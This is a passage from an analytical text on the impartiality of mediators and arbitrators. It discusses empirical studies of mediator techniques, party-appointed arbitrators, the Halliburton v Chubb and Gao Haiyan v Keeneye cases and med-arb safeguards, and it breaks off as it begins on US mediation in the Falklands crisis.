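In *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*, a companion to the district court study, observers for the Maryland Judiciary watched 135 cases in which parents disagreed about custody or visits. The researchers used the term "telling" for a group of mediator behaviours that included sharing opinions, offering solutions and assessing legal options. Telling had no significant link to any of the outcomes.

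Another group of mediator actions, "directing", included enforcing rules, explaining one parent to the other and advocating for one parent's ideas. When mediators did more of this, parents were less likely to say that the mediator had listened to and respected them. They were also more likely to file an adversarial motion within a year.

This fits Doreen's reaction to her mediator. The researchers grouped these behaviours together, so they cannot say whether the parents disliked being managed or disliked hearing the mediator take up the other parent's argument. Either differs from hearing an opinion addressed to both parents.

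In the custody cases, parents who spent more of the session in caucus, meeting privately with the mediator, were more likely to say that the mediator had respected them and had not taken sides. They also became more hopeless about the situation and less likely to believe they could work together. One explanation is that a parent alone with the mediator cannot compare how the mediator treats the two parents. If so, caucuses can protect a mediator's standing while making the dispute worse. The district court parties did not show the same benefit, and they reported more pressure the longer they spent in caucus.

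### Whether other studies agree

Patrick McDermott and Ruth Obar (2004) studied mediations of discrimination complaints at the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Charkoudian and colleagues note that the programme called itself facilitative, but its mediators used many evaluative techniques. Higher satisfaction did not go with more money, so a mediator's style may leave the parties happier without getting them better terms, or the reverse.

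The broadest evidence comes from a second ABA task force. Wissler (2017), in *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques*, reviewed 47 studies and found no technique with the same effect across all of them. Wissler (2018), in *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force*, counted the individual effects. When mediators offered opinions, evaluations or suggestions, settlement became more likely in 19 results, less likely in 2 and was unaffected in 21. The parties' relationships and views of the mediation improved in 7 results, got worse in 8 and did not change in 12.

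Pressure had clearer drawbacks. It increased settlement in 11 results, reduced it in 5 and had no effect in 14, but the parties' views and relationships improved in only 1 result, got worse in 6 and did not change in another 6. Wissler placed a style in this group if it contained any element of pressure, even if it also included an evaluation. A mediator who says $35,000 and explains why would belong in the opinion group, but urging the plaintiff to take it would put the mediator in the pressure group. The counts treat every study equally, regardless of the quality of its methods, so they are only a rough guide.

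The results may be mixed partly because mediators choose when to give opinions. If a mediator gives a figure only when the talks have stalled, those sessions will probably end worse than her others, and her opinions will look harmful even if they helped. Wissler adds that people may respond well to an action where they expect it and badly where they don't. Observing mediators is better than asking them what they remember doing, but it cannot show what the same parties would have thought if the mediator had not given an opinion.

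To find out what effect an evaluation has, researchers would have to assign disputes at random to mediation with or without one, and keep everything else the same. Wissler doubts that a mediator could follow a fixed script and still hold a meaningful session. Simulated disputes are easier to control, but the people in them lack the emotions and money worries of real litigants.

More recent work has not settled the matter. The 2019 article by Charkoudian and colleagues is the journal version of the district court study, so it is not an independent replication. Barendrecht (2026), in *Alternative Dispute Resolution*, reviews research on the whole field and reports that formal mediation and arbitration conclude only about 1.6 per cent of people's justice problems worldwide. Negotiation resolves far more of them. People who agree to mediate at a courthouse are therefore an unusual group, and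 others may react differently to a third party's opinion.

### When an opinion costs a mediator her standing

The Maryland analysis did not separate opinions that the parties had requested from those they hadn't, or early opinions from late ones. In an earlier survey, the ABA asked users whether their view of an assessment would depend on conditions such as whether anyone had requested it, how early it came, whether the mediator gave it in caucus, and how hard she pressed the parties to accept it. Between 25 and 60 per cent said yes, depending on the condition. These are the views of experienced lawyers, not measured effects, but they fit the other evidence reasonably well.

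An opinion is least risky when both sides have asked for it, because they have then accepted the mediator as an evaluator. If only the defendant asks what the claim is worth, an answer of $35,000 may look to the plaintiff like a favour to the defendant, so the mediator should get the plaintiff's agreement before answering. The ABA Section of Dispute Resolution suggests discussing before the session whether the mediator needs permission to give opinions. The dispute-resolution blog Indisputably also recommends that mediators, parties and lawyers negotiate the procedure, if possible before everyone meets. The parties should take part in that discussion themselves, because their lawyers may want an opinion more than they do.

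Timing matters because people care about being heard. If the mediator gives a figure of $35,000 ten minutes into the session, the plaintiff can reasonably suspect that she made up her mind from the file. The same figure is easier to accept after both sides have told their stories and failed to reach a deal on their own. By then the mediator can refer to what each of them said to show that she listened.

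The choice between a joint and a private opinion is harder. In a joint session, the plaintiff hears in front of her opponent that her claim is worth $35,000, less than half of what she hoped, and the defendant then has little reason to offer more. In a caucus, she can dispute the figure without losing face. But a mediator who gives private opinions may be tempted to tell each side something different. The mediator might say $35,000 to the plaintiff and $50,000 to the defendant to bring them closer to a settlement, and would lose the trust of both if they found out. The mediator can reduce this risk by giving both sides the same figure and reasons, and by telling them so.

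Pressuring a party probably damages a mediator's standing more than giving an opinion at a bad time. A mediator who says that a court would award about $35,000, and explains why, leaves the plaintiff free to disagree. If she tells the plaintiff to accept $35,000, she starts to sound like the defendant's negotiator. The plaintiff also needs to know that he can reject the figure without consequences, which is much harder to believe if the mediator may later decide the case, as could happen in the process at issue in *Gao Haiyan v Keeneye*.

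## Arbitrators appointed by one party

An arbitrator's ruling binds both sides, so they have even more reason to care who she is than they would with a mediator. In large international disputes, each side usually names one arbitrator, and a third person chairs the tribunal. The two arbitrators may pick the chair, or the parties may agree on one. If nobody can agree, an arbitral institution or a court chooses.

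Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, describes the appointment of arbitrators by each party as the norm in international arbitration and finds early examples in treaties from 1794 onwards. The practice began as a protection against bias. A company in dispute with a foreign government does not want that government's judges to decide the case. If each side names an arbitrator, neither side's nationality or legal culture controls the tribunal.

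Both appointees must still be impartial, but parties have little incentive to choose them for their impartiality. The arbitrator Juan Fernández-Armesto, whom Rogers cites, compares the choice to a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides could name impartial people, but neither wants to do so if its opponent names an ally.

### Choosing an ally and creating one

Suppose the carpet cleaner and the couple from Michigan had each named an arbitrator. The cleaner might choose someone from his own trade who thinks customers never leave the door open, and who would favour the cleaner no matter who had appointed him. The couple might choose a retired judge with no views on carpets, who then favours them because they chose her. Researchers call the first a selection effect and the second an affiliation effect.

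Researchers cannot easily separate the two using past cases, because parties don't pick arbitrators at random. For *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017), Puig and Strezhnev ran an experiment on professional arbitrators. *The David Effect and ISDS* (2017), their companion paper from the same survey, explains the method. In autumn 2015, Puig and Strezhnev emailed 28,832 addresses from the lists of arbitral institutions, although many no longer worked. They received 628 responses, and 257 people answered the main question about a dispute between an investor and a state. Nearly 16 per cent of those surveyed had decided such disputes, and a large majority had arbitrated commercial ones.

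Each participant read a short description of a case in which a foreign company accused a government of treating it unfairly and seizing its investment. In the scenario, the participant sat on the tribunal, which had already decided who won. Some read that the company had appointed them, some that the government had, and some that the two sides had jointly. The rest were not told who had appointed them. The researchers also randomly varied which side had won and how wealthy the two countries were. They then asked how the tribunal should divide the legal costs.

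They chose costs because a short description could not include enough detail for a ruling on the case itself, and because the rules leave costs largely to the arbitrators' discretion. The median company in an investment case spends about $3.1 million on legal costs.

In *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, a Wolters Kluwer summary based on 266 participants, Puig compares arbitrators appointed by one party with "blind" arbitrators, who did not know who had chosen them. Those appointed by one party were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay. In a hypothetical dispute between a company and a government, suppose 30 in 100 blind arbitrators would make the government pay. About 50 in 100 would do so if the company had appointed them.

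The parties were imaginary, so the participants could not expect a fee or another appointment from them, and no party had picked the participants for their views. Being told who had appointed them was enough to change their decisions, though some may have brought habits from real cases, where their decisions could affect future work.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the emails led to a completed answer. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among those who took part, but arbitrators who ignored the survey might react differently. Rogers also quotes the empirical researcher Susan Franck, who distinguishes answering a hypothetical question in a survey of thirty to forty minutes from spending two or three years on a case. Real arbitrators decide in groups, so two appointees who lean in opposite directions may leave the decision to the chair. Puig accepts that the experiment cannot show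 how individual biases affect a whole tribunal.

Rogers adds that other biases may offset this one. One such bias may be sympathy for poorer countries, since arbitrators in the same survey were about 14 points more likely to award costs to a winner from the poorer category of country. That sympathy will offset the affiliation effect when the other side appointed the arbitrator, but add to it when the poorer country did.

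### The argument over dissents

In 2010 Jan Paulsson, a prominent arbitrator, called party appointment a "moral hazard" and an unprincipled tradition. Another arbitrator, Albert Jan van den Berg, then published figures from investment cases showing that almost every dissent by a party-appointed arbitrator favoured the party that had appointed him. He argued that an arbitrator should dissent only if the process was fundamentally flawed or somebody has threatened him, and not merely because he believes the majority has the law wrong.

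In Puig's own count, a lower share of dissents, about 65 per cent, favoured the appointing party, and the rest did not clearly favour anyone. Neither researcher found an arbitrator dissenting against the party that had appointed them.

Rogers objects that both counts treat every separate opinion as a dissent. In a case Wena Hotels brought against Egypt, the arbitrator Egypt had appointed wrote a two-sentence opinion saying he was not persuaded that interest should compound quarterly, but agreed with the rest of the award, including compound interest. An opinion like this may help the losing side accept the result, because the arbitrator it appointed agreed that it should lose.

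Separate opinions are also uncommon. They appeared in 22 per cent of van den Berg's cases and about 16 per cent of Puig's, so the losing side's appointee signed the award in roughly four cases out of five. Van den Berg replied that the rate in commercial arbitration was only about 8 per cent.

The high rate of agreement is good evidence that most appointees are not simply advocates for their side. It is weaker evidence that they are impartial, since an arbitrator may sign an award she disagrees with. Strezhnev found that arbitrators who dissented were less likely to become chairs later, which gives them a reason not to dissent. The absence of dissents by the winner's appointee is also hard to explain by chance. If appointment made no difference, that appointee should sometimes have thought the loser was right. This pattern could be due to selection, affiliation or both, and the experiment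 helps distinguish them in a way that counting dissents cannot.

### Why parties want to keep the practice

Defenders of party appointment say that people trust a tribunal they helped to choose. In a 2017 survey by the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner, which Rogers cites, 79 per cent of respondents thought that appointing an arbitrator gave a party more confidence in the process. Two thirds wanted to keep the practice, and only 7 per cent had a lot of confidence that institutions would make good appointments.

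This defence resembles the argument for voice. A party that loses by a unanimous decision knows that someone it chose has heard its case. Its acceptance of the decision matters because courts do not normally review whether an arbitrator got the merits right, and the system depends on most losers paying voluntarily.

But a party that trusts its own appointee may still distrust its opponent's. In a border dispute between Croatia and Slovenia, recordings emerged in 2015 that appeared to show Slovenia's appointee discussing the tribunal's secret deliberations with someone on Slovenia's side. Croatia withdrew from the arbitration. Replacement arbitrators took over and the tribunal issued an award in 2017, but Croatia refused to recognise it. The whole tribunal had lost its standing with Croatia because of one member's misconduct, and did not regain it after he was replaced.

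Rogers wants to keep party-appointed arbitrators but describe their job more honestly. Each would act as a kind of devil's advocate, making sure the tribunal took the appointing party's arguments seriously and did not reach agreement too quickly. This resembles the proposal that mediators declare their biases. The parties would know what to expect, but people outside the case, such as taxpayers who must fund an award against their government, might find it harder to accept a tribunal with two declared sympathisers.

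### Halliburton v Chubb

An arbitrator may also acquire a tie to one side after a case begins. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020) reports a dispute that followed the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Halliburton, which provided cementing and well-monitoring services, and Transocean, which owned the rig, had both worked for BP. Chubb insured Halliburton but refused its claim, so the two went to arbitration in London.

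Halliburton and Chubb each named an arbitrator, but the two appointees could not agree on a chair. In 2015 the High Court appointed Kenneth Rokison, an experienced English arbitrator whom Chubb had proposed and Halliburton had opposed. Later that year Rokison accepted an appointment from Chubb in a second arbitration, over a claim by Transocean about the same explosion. In 2016 he joined a third, between Transocean and another insurer. He told Transocean about the Halliburton case before accepting the second appointment, but he did not tell Halliburton about either later appointment.

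Halliburton found out late in 2016 and asked the court to remove the arbitrator. Chubb was paying him for work on a related case. Chubb could also see how he responded to arguments there and use what it learned against Halliburton, which had not known that the other case existed.

English courts decide such challenges by the test of apparent bias. They ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer, having considered the facts, would conclude that there was a real possibility that the arbitrator was biased. The challenger does not have to prove actual bias, or even that bias was more likely than not, but losing trust in the arbitrator is not enough. The observer is an imaginary outsider who understands how the field works and is neither complacent nor unduly suspicious. The Arbitration Act 1996 allows a court to remove an arbitrator if there are "justifiable doubts" about his impartiality,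 which the Supreme Court treated as the same test. Courts also apply it to arbitrators whose earlier role in the dispute raises doubts, as in *Gao Haiyan v Keeneye*.

The courts agreed that Rokison could stay, but for different reasons. According to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, the High Court saw no appearance of bias in the new appointments and therefore no duty to disclose them. Addleshaw Goddard's *International arbitration a missed opportunity* explains that the Court of Appeal thought he should have disclosed the appointments, but did not think an objective observer would see a real possibility of bias.

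In November 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Halliburton's appeal, but held that Rokison had broken a legal duty by not telling Halliburton about his second appointment from Chubb. The court concluded that the observer would not infer unconscious bias from his silence, for several reasons (Intelligent Insurer, 2020). The law on disclosure had been unclear at the time. The Halliburton case had started first, which might explain why Rokison thought to tell Transocean about it but not to tell Halliburton about the later cases. Those cases were likely to be decided on a preliminary question about the wording of the policies, so the evidence would overlap little, and he had offered to resign from them if that question did not end them. He had received no secret payment, and he had answered Halliburton's complaint courteously.

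The timing of the test for apparent bias helped the arbitrator. The court assessed whether he had a duty to disclose based on the circumstances when the duty arose, but it assessed apparent bias as of the hearing to remove him. By then his explanation and his offer to resign were known, although Halliburton had lost confidence in him before hearing either.

The observer's knowledge of the field can also change the result. 4 Pump Court's *Halliburton v Chubb in the Supreme Court* notes that users of maritime arbitration expect overlapping appointments and may find them useful, so failing to disclose one is less likely to suggest bias. Such appointments are uncommon in arbitrations under International Chamber of Commerce rules, where they look more suspicious. CMS Law-Now's *UK Supreme Court gives judgment in Halliburton v Chubb* (2020) stresses, however, that party-appointed arbitrators owe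 the same duty of impartiality as independent ones.

So an arbitrator can pass the legal test after losing his standing with one side. A court has good reason to judge bias as an outside observer would, because otherwise a party that expected to lose could remove an arbitrator just by claiming to distrust him. But the ruling that kept Rokison in his post gave Halliburton little reason to trust him again.

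### What arbitrators must disclose

Parliament has since written the duty into the *Arbitration Act 2025*, whose disclosure rules took effect on 1 August 2025. Anyone approached about an appointment must disclose, as soon as reasonably practical, any circumstances that might reasonably give rise to justifiable doubts about their impartiality. Once appointed, they owe the same duty to all the parties until the case ends. The duty covers what they ought reasonably to know as well as what they do know, and the parties cannot agree to waive it.

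The International Bar Association's 2024 guidelines on conflicts of interest are not law, but arbitrators and courts often consult them. Under the guidelines, an arbitrator should disclose facts that might raise doubts "in the eyes of the parties", a test that is closer to the idea of standing than the English observer is. She should normally disclose that the same party has appointed her at least twice in the past three years, or that she has served in a related case involving one of the parties during that time. If she isn't sure whether to disclose something, she should. If confidentiality prevents her, she should turn down the appointment or resign. But under the guidelines, a failure to disclose does not necessarily mean there is a conflict.

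Disclosure would probably have prevented much of the damage in *Halliburton*. Halliburton could have objected before Rokison took the second case, or agreed to it on conditions. Disclosure also costs little compared with a challenge that goes through three courts. It can do little about the affiliation effect, though, because everyone already knows which side appointed whom. Disclosure also helps only a party that can judge what the information means, and someone who goes to arbitration once in a lifetime may not be able to.

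### Repeat players in consumer arbitration

Many consumers agree to arbitration in the small print when they open an account. American brokerage firms all use such clauses. If a customer later claims that a broker's bad advice lost her money, both sides receive a randomly generated list of arbitrators, and each can strike some of the names. Neither side can appoint an arbitrator alone, but the firm has usually been through the process many times.

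*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* examines roughly 9,000 of these securities cases. The average firm had taken part in 81. Some arbitrators consistently awarded consumers less than others did, and the researchers classed them as friendlier to the industry. Although the lists were random, these arbitrators were about 40 per cent more likely to be selected than those friendlier to consumers.

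Firms might also do well in arbitration because they can settle the claims they expect to lose, hire better lawyers and learn from experience how to present a case. Those advantages could explain why firms win, but they don't readily explain which arbitrators remain after both sides strike names from a random list. The researchers argue that firms know the arbitrators' records and strike the ones who favour consumers, while most consumers know little about the names they strike. The data support this, because better-informed consumers also ended up with more favourable arbitrators. One weakness is that an arbitrator's record partly reflects the cases she heard, so a run of weak consumer claims could make her look friendlier to the industry than she is.

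A more familiar suspicion is that arbitrators favour firms to win more work from them. Arbitrators in the researchers' model have a similar incentive to lean towards the industry, because they earn a fee only if the parties select them and firms are better than consumers at avoiding arbitrators they dislike. In the published version of the study, the researchers estimate that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average consumer award by about $60,000. Roughly 40 per cent of that gain would come from removing the lean towards industry, which even a well-informed consumer cannot avoid by striking names because the whole pool shares it. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how arbitrators compete.

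Repeat appointments do not always have this effect. In *The Repeat Appointment Factor*, Kapeliuk (2010) found no bias in the decisions of investment arbitrators whom parties had appointed repeatedly. One possible reason is that both sides in those cases usually have specialist lawyers who know the arbitrators. The consumer's problem may have less to do with repeat appointments than with facing an opponent who knows far more about the candidates.

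### Joint selection and blind appointment

When both sides choose an arbitrator together, neither can complain that she is the other side's arbitrator. Joint selection works best when both sides know about the same amount about the candidates. In the securities cases, the selection process favoured one side even though both had the same formal right to strike names. Publishing arbitrators' past awards in a form that consumers can understand would reduce this advantage.

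Published records can distort decisions too. *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy* analyses a mathematical model in which each party can veto an arbitrator it believes to be biased. An arbitrator who wants future work then has a reason to look balanced. If she has ruled for employers in nine of her last ten cases, she may be tempted to rule against the next employer even if the employee's claim is weak. Her record would look more balanced, but the employer would have lost because of disputes it had no part in.

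In a blind appointment, each party still chooses an arbitrator, but the arbitrators do not learn who chose them. This targets the affiliation effect directly and keeps some of the confidence parties get from choosing. The International Institute for Conflict Prevention and Resolution (CPR), an American body, offers a version called screened selection. Davis, a lawyer at the firm Aceris, wrote in 2017 that no reported case had used it. The experiment is therefore still the main evidence that blinding works, and it measured arbitrators' decisions, not whether the parties trusted them more.

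It may be difficult to keep arbitrators from knowing who appointed them. Parties often interview candidates before appointing them, and would have to stop. Conflict checks could also reveal this, for example if an arbitrator disclosed that she had worked with one of the parties before. Florence Jaeger, commenting on Puig's summary, pointed out that arbitrators might also guess who had appointed them once they heard the arguments, because each would recognise the side that shared her views.

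Blinding also does not reduce the selection effect. The cleaner could still choose the man from his own trade, who would think that customers never leave the door open. If the couple found out that the cleaner had picked him, they would have little reason to care whether he knew it.

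## Gao Haiyan v Keeneye, where mediation was followed by a ruling

In med-arb, short for mediation-arbitration, one person mediates a dispute and then decides it if the parties do not settle. In the carpet dispute, the retired contractor could spend the morning helping the couple and the cleaner look for a deal, then rule on the $500 in the afternoon if they found none. Arbitrators can also pause a case they are hearing, try to mediate it, and go back to deciding it if that fails. Some lawyers call this arb-med, but it leaves the parties in much the same position, because the person who heard them bargain then decides their case.

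Having an arbitrator also mediate has practical advantages. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Hong Kong courts consider the mediation arbitration procedure* (2011) points out that arbitrators already know the case, the parties and their lawyers, so they can help the parties choose a good moment to negotiate. An early deal saves the fees for a full hearing, and the tribunal can record it as an award, which may make it easier to enforce abroad. The parties also know that the dispute will end even if the talks fail. In mainland China, arbitrators and judges often switch between mediating and deciding a case, as Heller explains in *The Public Policy Exception in Hong Kong* (2013).

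Lawyers trained in the English tradition tend to be warier. In *Gao Haiyan v Keeneye*, a Hong Kong judge refused to enforce a mainland award because of how the arbitrators had tried to mediate, but three appeal judges overruled him.

### A coal mine, a dinner and an award

Gao Haiyan and Xie Heping, a married couple, had an interest in a mainland coal mine through a Hong Kong company. Arbitration Law Monthly's *Failed mediation* reports that in 2008 they transferred their shares in that company to two others, Keeneye and New Purple. They later said they had signed under duress. According to Heller, they had spent six months in detention by the time they signed, after a quarrel over the running of the mine. Heller also reports that they argued the price did not reflect the mine's value.

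Keeneye's side started an arbitration in the mainland city of Xi'an, as the contract provided, and asked the tribunal to confirm the transfer. Each side named one arbitrator, and a third chaired the tribunal. The tribunal then asked whether the parties would try mediation. Keeneye later said it had only indicated that it was willing, but the first Hong Kong judge found that both sides had consented.

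The tribunal then proposed that Keeneye's side pay the couple RMB 250 million. In return, the tribunal would decide that the transfer was valid. It chose Zhou Jian, the arbitrator the couple had nominated, and Pan Junxin, secretary general of the Xi'an Arbitration Commission, to deliver the proposal. Pan was not a member of the tribunal.

In March 2010 Pan and Zhou had dinner at the Shangri-La hotel in Xi'an with Zeng Wei, a shareholder in a company on Keeneye's side. Gao, Xie and Keeneye's lawyer were not there. Pan told Zeng the figure and asked him to "work on" Keeneye.

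Keeneye refused to pay. According to HFW's *An apprehension of apparent bias* (2011), Keeneye instead told the tribunal in a written submission that the couple would "behave improperly whenever they have some money" and that RMB 60 million would be a very favourable offer. In June 2010 the tribunal ruled that the transfer was invalid. It recommended, but did not require, that the couple pay Keeneye RMB 50 million in compensation.

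Keeneye asked a court in Xi'an to set the award aside for bias, and lost. When Gao and Xie took the award to Hong Kong to enforce it, Keeneye objected again.

### How the Hong Kong judges disagreed

Mr Justice Reyes refused enforcement in April 2011. He found no actual bias, but thought Keeneye had shown apparent bias under the same test the English courts applied in *Halliburton*. In December the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed him, in a judgment by Vice-President Tang. The table draws on three legal briefings from 2011: Clifford Chance's *Shenanigans in Shangri-La* for Reyes's reasons, Hogan Lovells' *Hong Kong Court of Appeal confirms public policy criteria* for Tang's, and Mondaq's *Med-Arb and bias* for both.

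| Point in dispute | Reyes | Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching Zeng | An observer would fear that the mediators chose him for his influence over Keeneye | He would hardly have agreed to seek RMB 250 million from Keeneye without authority from the people behind it |
| "Work on" | The mediators seemed to be pushing their own plan | The phrase is common on the mainland and did not imply pressure |
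| Dinner at a hotel | An observer would feel "a palpable sense of unease" | A mainland court could better judge whether this was acceptable |
| The figures | The mediators proposed RMB 250 million without knowing whether the couple would take it, and the award was very different | The proposal had no connection with the RMB 50 million in the award |
| Keeneye's failure to complain | A complaint might have antagonised the tribunal, and Pan might have ruled on it | Keeneye carried on and made a counter-offer, so it gave up its right to object |
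| The Xi'an court's decision | Hong Kong had to apply its own public policy | The decision was not binding but deserved serious weight |

Tang's argument from local practice is persuasive about the dinner but less so about the choice of mediators. People who agree to arbitrate in Xi'an can expect arbitrators there to follow local customs, and a judge in Hong Kong may not know what those are. But as Gu and Zhang explain in *The Keeneye Case*, the Xi'an commission's own rules allowed the tribunal or its presiding arbitrator to mediate, and anyone else needed the parties' approval. Zhou was not presiding, and Pan was not an arbitrator in the case. On this point Reyes was relying on the rules the parties had adopted rather than on Hong Kong customs, though the Xi'an court had found no breach.

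Heller notes that mainland law required an arbitrator to withdraw after meeting a party in private or accepting a party's invitation to dinner. Pan and Zhou may have stayed within the law, because they had invited Zeng and the Xi'an court treated the meeting as part of an agreed mediation. But the rule suggests that such dinners caused unease on the mainland too.

The figures are less damning than they look, because the two payments were for different things and went in opposite directions. Under the proposal Keeneye would have paid the couple and kept the shares, whereas the award took the shares away and recommended that the couple pay Keeneye. Clifford Chance mistakenly reported that the award recommended a payment from Keeneye to the couple, which would mean that the tribunal had cut its own figure by four fifths. A tribunal that thought Keeneye had paid far too little for the shares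 could consistently have wanted it either to pay much more or to give them back and recover some of its money.

The tribunal offered to uphold a transfer that it later declared invalid, and this needs more explanation. The couple could have agreed to let the transfer stand in return for more money, but the tribunal had not found out whether they would. It must have looked to Keeneye as if the tribunal had put a favourable ruling up for sale and then punished the company for not paying.

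### Waiver and the fear of complaining

Waiver means losing a right to object by not using it in time. The Court of Appeal said that a party could not "wait and see how his claims turn out" before alleging bias. Otherwise Keeneye could have kept quiet, accepted the award if it won and attacked it if it lost. Tang observed that Keeneye would not have complained if the tribunal had accepted its suggestion. Under the commission's rules, too, a party that knew of a breach and carried on had waived its objection.

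The rule is sensible, but it is hard on parties in med-arb. Keeneye would have had to accuse the arbitrators of bias while they were still deciding its case. Reyes called its response a "clumsy compromise" between objecting and keeping the tribunal friendly. Keeneye's counter-offer of RMB 60 million is better evidence than silence that it still accepted the tribunal, because the company was actively using the process, though a party might also bargain out of fear.

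Commentators disagree about whether the appeal ruling requires proof of actual bias before a Hong Kong court will refuse an award on public policy grounds. Heller thinks it does, while Hogan Lovells thinks apparent bias can still be enough. Gu and Zhang worry that Hong Kong's standard is so strict that parties with real grievances struggle to meet it. Even so, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Enforcement of Mainland PRC award refused in Hong Kong* reports a 2023 case in which a judge refused to enforce an award from Chengdu because of "serious irregularities" in the conduct of an arbitrator who attended by video.

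### What the parties say in private

Reyes did not object to med-arb in principle, but he thought it raised obvious problems with impartiality. Mediators often meet each side alone, which arbitrators must not do, so someone who has filled both roles may base a ruling on something one party never had a chance to answer.

*Keeneye* is a weak test of this because the judges were concerned with what Pan and Zhou told Zeng, not with anything he confided to them. *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation* (Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy, 1988) provides better evidence, drawn from observing 51 hearings at a dispute centre in western New York. In private meetings the parties were less hostile, gave the mediator more information and suggested more new solutions than in joint sessions. But they were also especially likely to praise their own position and criticise the other side, who was not there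 to correct them. The mediators gave more support to the person who had brought the complaint.

An ordinary mediator can manage this risk, but an arbitrator who has heard the same things may find it hard to disregard them when she rules. Suppose the carpet cleaner tells the contractor in private that he would settle for $200. That has no bearing on whether the couple kept the basement door open, but she may feel that an award of $200 would satisfy everybody, which would leave him worse off than if he had said nothing.

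### Pressure from someone who will later rule

If a mediator will later decide the case, her suggestions may sound like warnings, whatever she intends. Zeng testified that Pan had told him the arbitration would end with the contract held valid and RMB 250 million going to the couple. Pan headed the commission and had one of the arbitrators beside him, so this was more than a guess about what a court might do.

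*Intravention* (Conlon, Carnevale and Murnighan, 1991) tested how the power to impose an outcome changes a third party's behaviour. Each of 222 business students was asked to help two managers, who were in fact computer programs, settle a dispute over three issues. The researchers told about half the students that they were the managers' equals and could only mediate. They told the rest that they were the managers' boss and could mediate, impose a settlement or leave the talks. The researchers also varied how readily the programs made concessions, whether the student had a personal interest in the result, and whether the student gained when the managers did well. Students earned lottery tickets for cash prizes based on the final agreement.

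Of the 110 students who could impose an outcome, 72 did so within the eight rounds. They did it more often when the programs were stubborn (44 cases) than when they were cooperative (28). The students with this power also put more pressure on the managers than the mediators did, and were more confident that their messages had an effect. They thought agreement was less likely, even though the programs made the same offers to both groups. Having the power to decide seems to have made the students think the dispute had a greater need for a decision.

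The students did not generally abuse their power to impose an outcome. Only 8 of the 72 imposed outcomes served the student's own interest at the managers' expense, and 13 favoured one manager over the other. Another 19 were simple compromises. The remaining 32 gave both managers more than a compromise would have, by letting each win on the issue that mattered most to them. These made up 57 per cent of the outcomes imposed in the second half of the talks, against 37 per cent in the first. Waiting may have helped the students understand the dispute, but those who had reason to care about the managers also waited longer, which could explain the difference.

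The experiment had no real disputants, so it does not show how they would react. The students who could impose a settlement also had the role of the managers' boss, and Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the difference. The students could also walk away if the talks failed, whereas an arbitrator in med-arb must then rule.

In a 1987 field experiment with real disputants at a community mediation centre, which Conlon and colleagues summarise, McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt found that mediators who would later arbitrate the same dispute were more forceful than those who would not. The parties, however, were less hostile and did more to solve the problem when the third party could control the outcome. This is a benefit of med-arb, but people may behave well in front of a future arbitrator without trusting her more.

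### A proposal that commits its author

Unlike an ordinary mediator, an arbitrator who values a claim while mediating will have to rule on it if the parties don't settle, and they will compare her award with the figure she named. If she names $35,000 and later awards that sum, the party who refused it will suspect that she had made up her mind before the hearing ended. If she awards something quite different, the loser may think she is punishing a refusal. Keeneye made the second complaint, and Reyes treated the award as the decisive point.

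This can happen even without private meetings or pressure. An arbitrator can avoid it by letting the parties make all the proposals, but she then loses much of the advantage of knowing the case.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Hong Kong's Arbitration Ordinance allows an arbitrator to mediate if the parties consent in writing. Written consent takes almost no effort, and it would have prevented the argument over whether Keeneye had agreed or only seemed willing. But agreeing to "mediation" in general is not enough, because both sides in *Keeneye* might have signed such a form without expecting Pan to take part or Zeng to receive the proposal. A useful consent would name the mediator and state whether she may hold private meetings or propose terms, and that she will decide the case if the talks fail.

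A party may be as afraid to refuse an arbitrator's invitation to mediate as Keeneye was to complain, so it would be better for the arbitral institution to ask and not tell the arbitrator who refused. The parties could also be asked again after the talks fail, when they know what the mediator has heard, whether they consent to her ruling on the case. But a side that expects to lose could then easily remove her by refusing, and the other side would have to pay for a new arbitrator.

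The ordinance also requires the arbitrator to tell all the parties any confidential information from the mediation that is material to the case. This lets the other side answer an accusation made in its absence. But people who know about the rule will say less in private, and candour is the main reason for meeting them alone. Disclosure also can't make an arbitrator forget what she has heard. If she reveals that the cleaner would take $200, the couple know it too. Wolters Kluwer's *Arb-med procedures and enforcement in Hong Kong* predicts that the rule will push arbitrators towards giving opinions on the case instead of holding private talks. Arbitrators would then hear fewer confidences, but they would be more likely to commit themselves to a view too early.

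The most direct solution to all these problems is to use a different person for the second stage. The parties can speak freely to a mediator who will never rule, and the arbitrator has no earlier settlement figure to defend. Reyes noted that many arbitrators already decline to mediate their own cases. Heller reports that the 2012 rules of CIETAC, China's main commission for international disputes, let parties mediate outside the tribunal if both agree. However, parties who use two people have to pay both and explain the case twice, and they may behave less well in front of a mediator who will not decide the case.

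Mediating and deciding also have to be completely separate. Sending Pan to the Shangri-La did not separate them, because the tribunal had devised the proposal itself, and Zhou both attended the dinner and helped decide the case.

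## The United States as mediator in the Falklands crisis

Governments that mediate between other governments usually have a stake in the dispute and can rarely rule on it. Carnevale and Choi, in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, call this "emergent" mediation, because the mediator already has dealings with the disputants and interests of its own to protect. A court mediator with such ties would have to disclose them and probably withdraw. Governments often accept a mediator they know is closer to their opponent, because it may be the only one available or the only one the opponent listens to.

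### Haig between London and Buenos Aires

On 2 April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory 400 miles from its coast. Argentina claims the islands and calls them the Malvinas. Margaret Thatcher's government sent a fleet to take them back. Britain was one of America's closest allies, but the United States also valued Argentina's military rulers, who were helping it against left-wing movements in Central America. The American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, spent much of April flying between London and Buenos Aires to seek a settlement.

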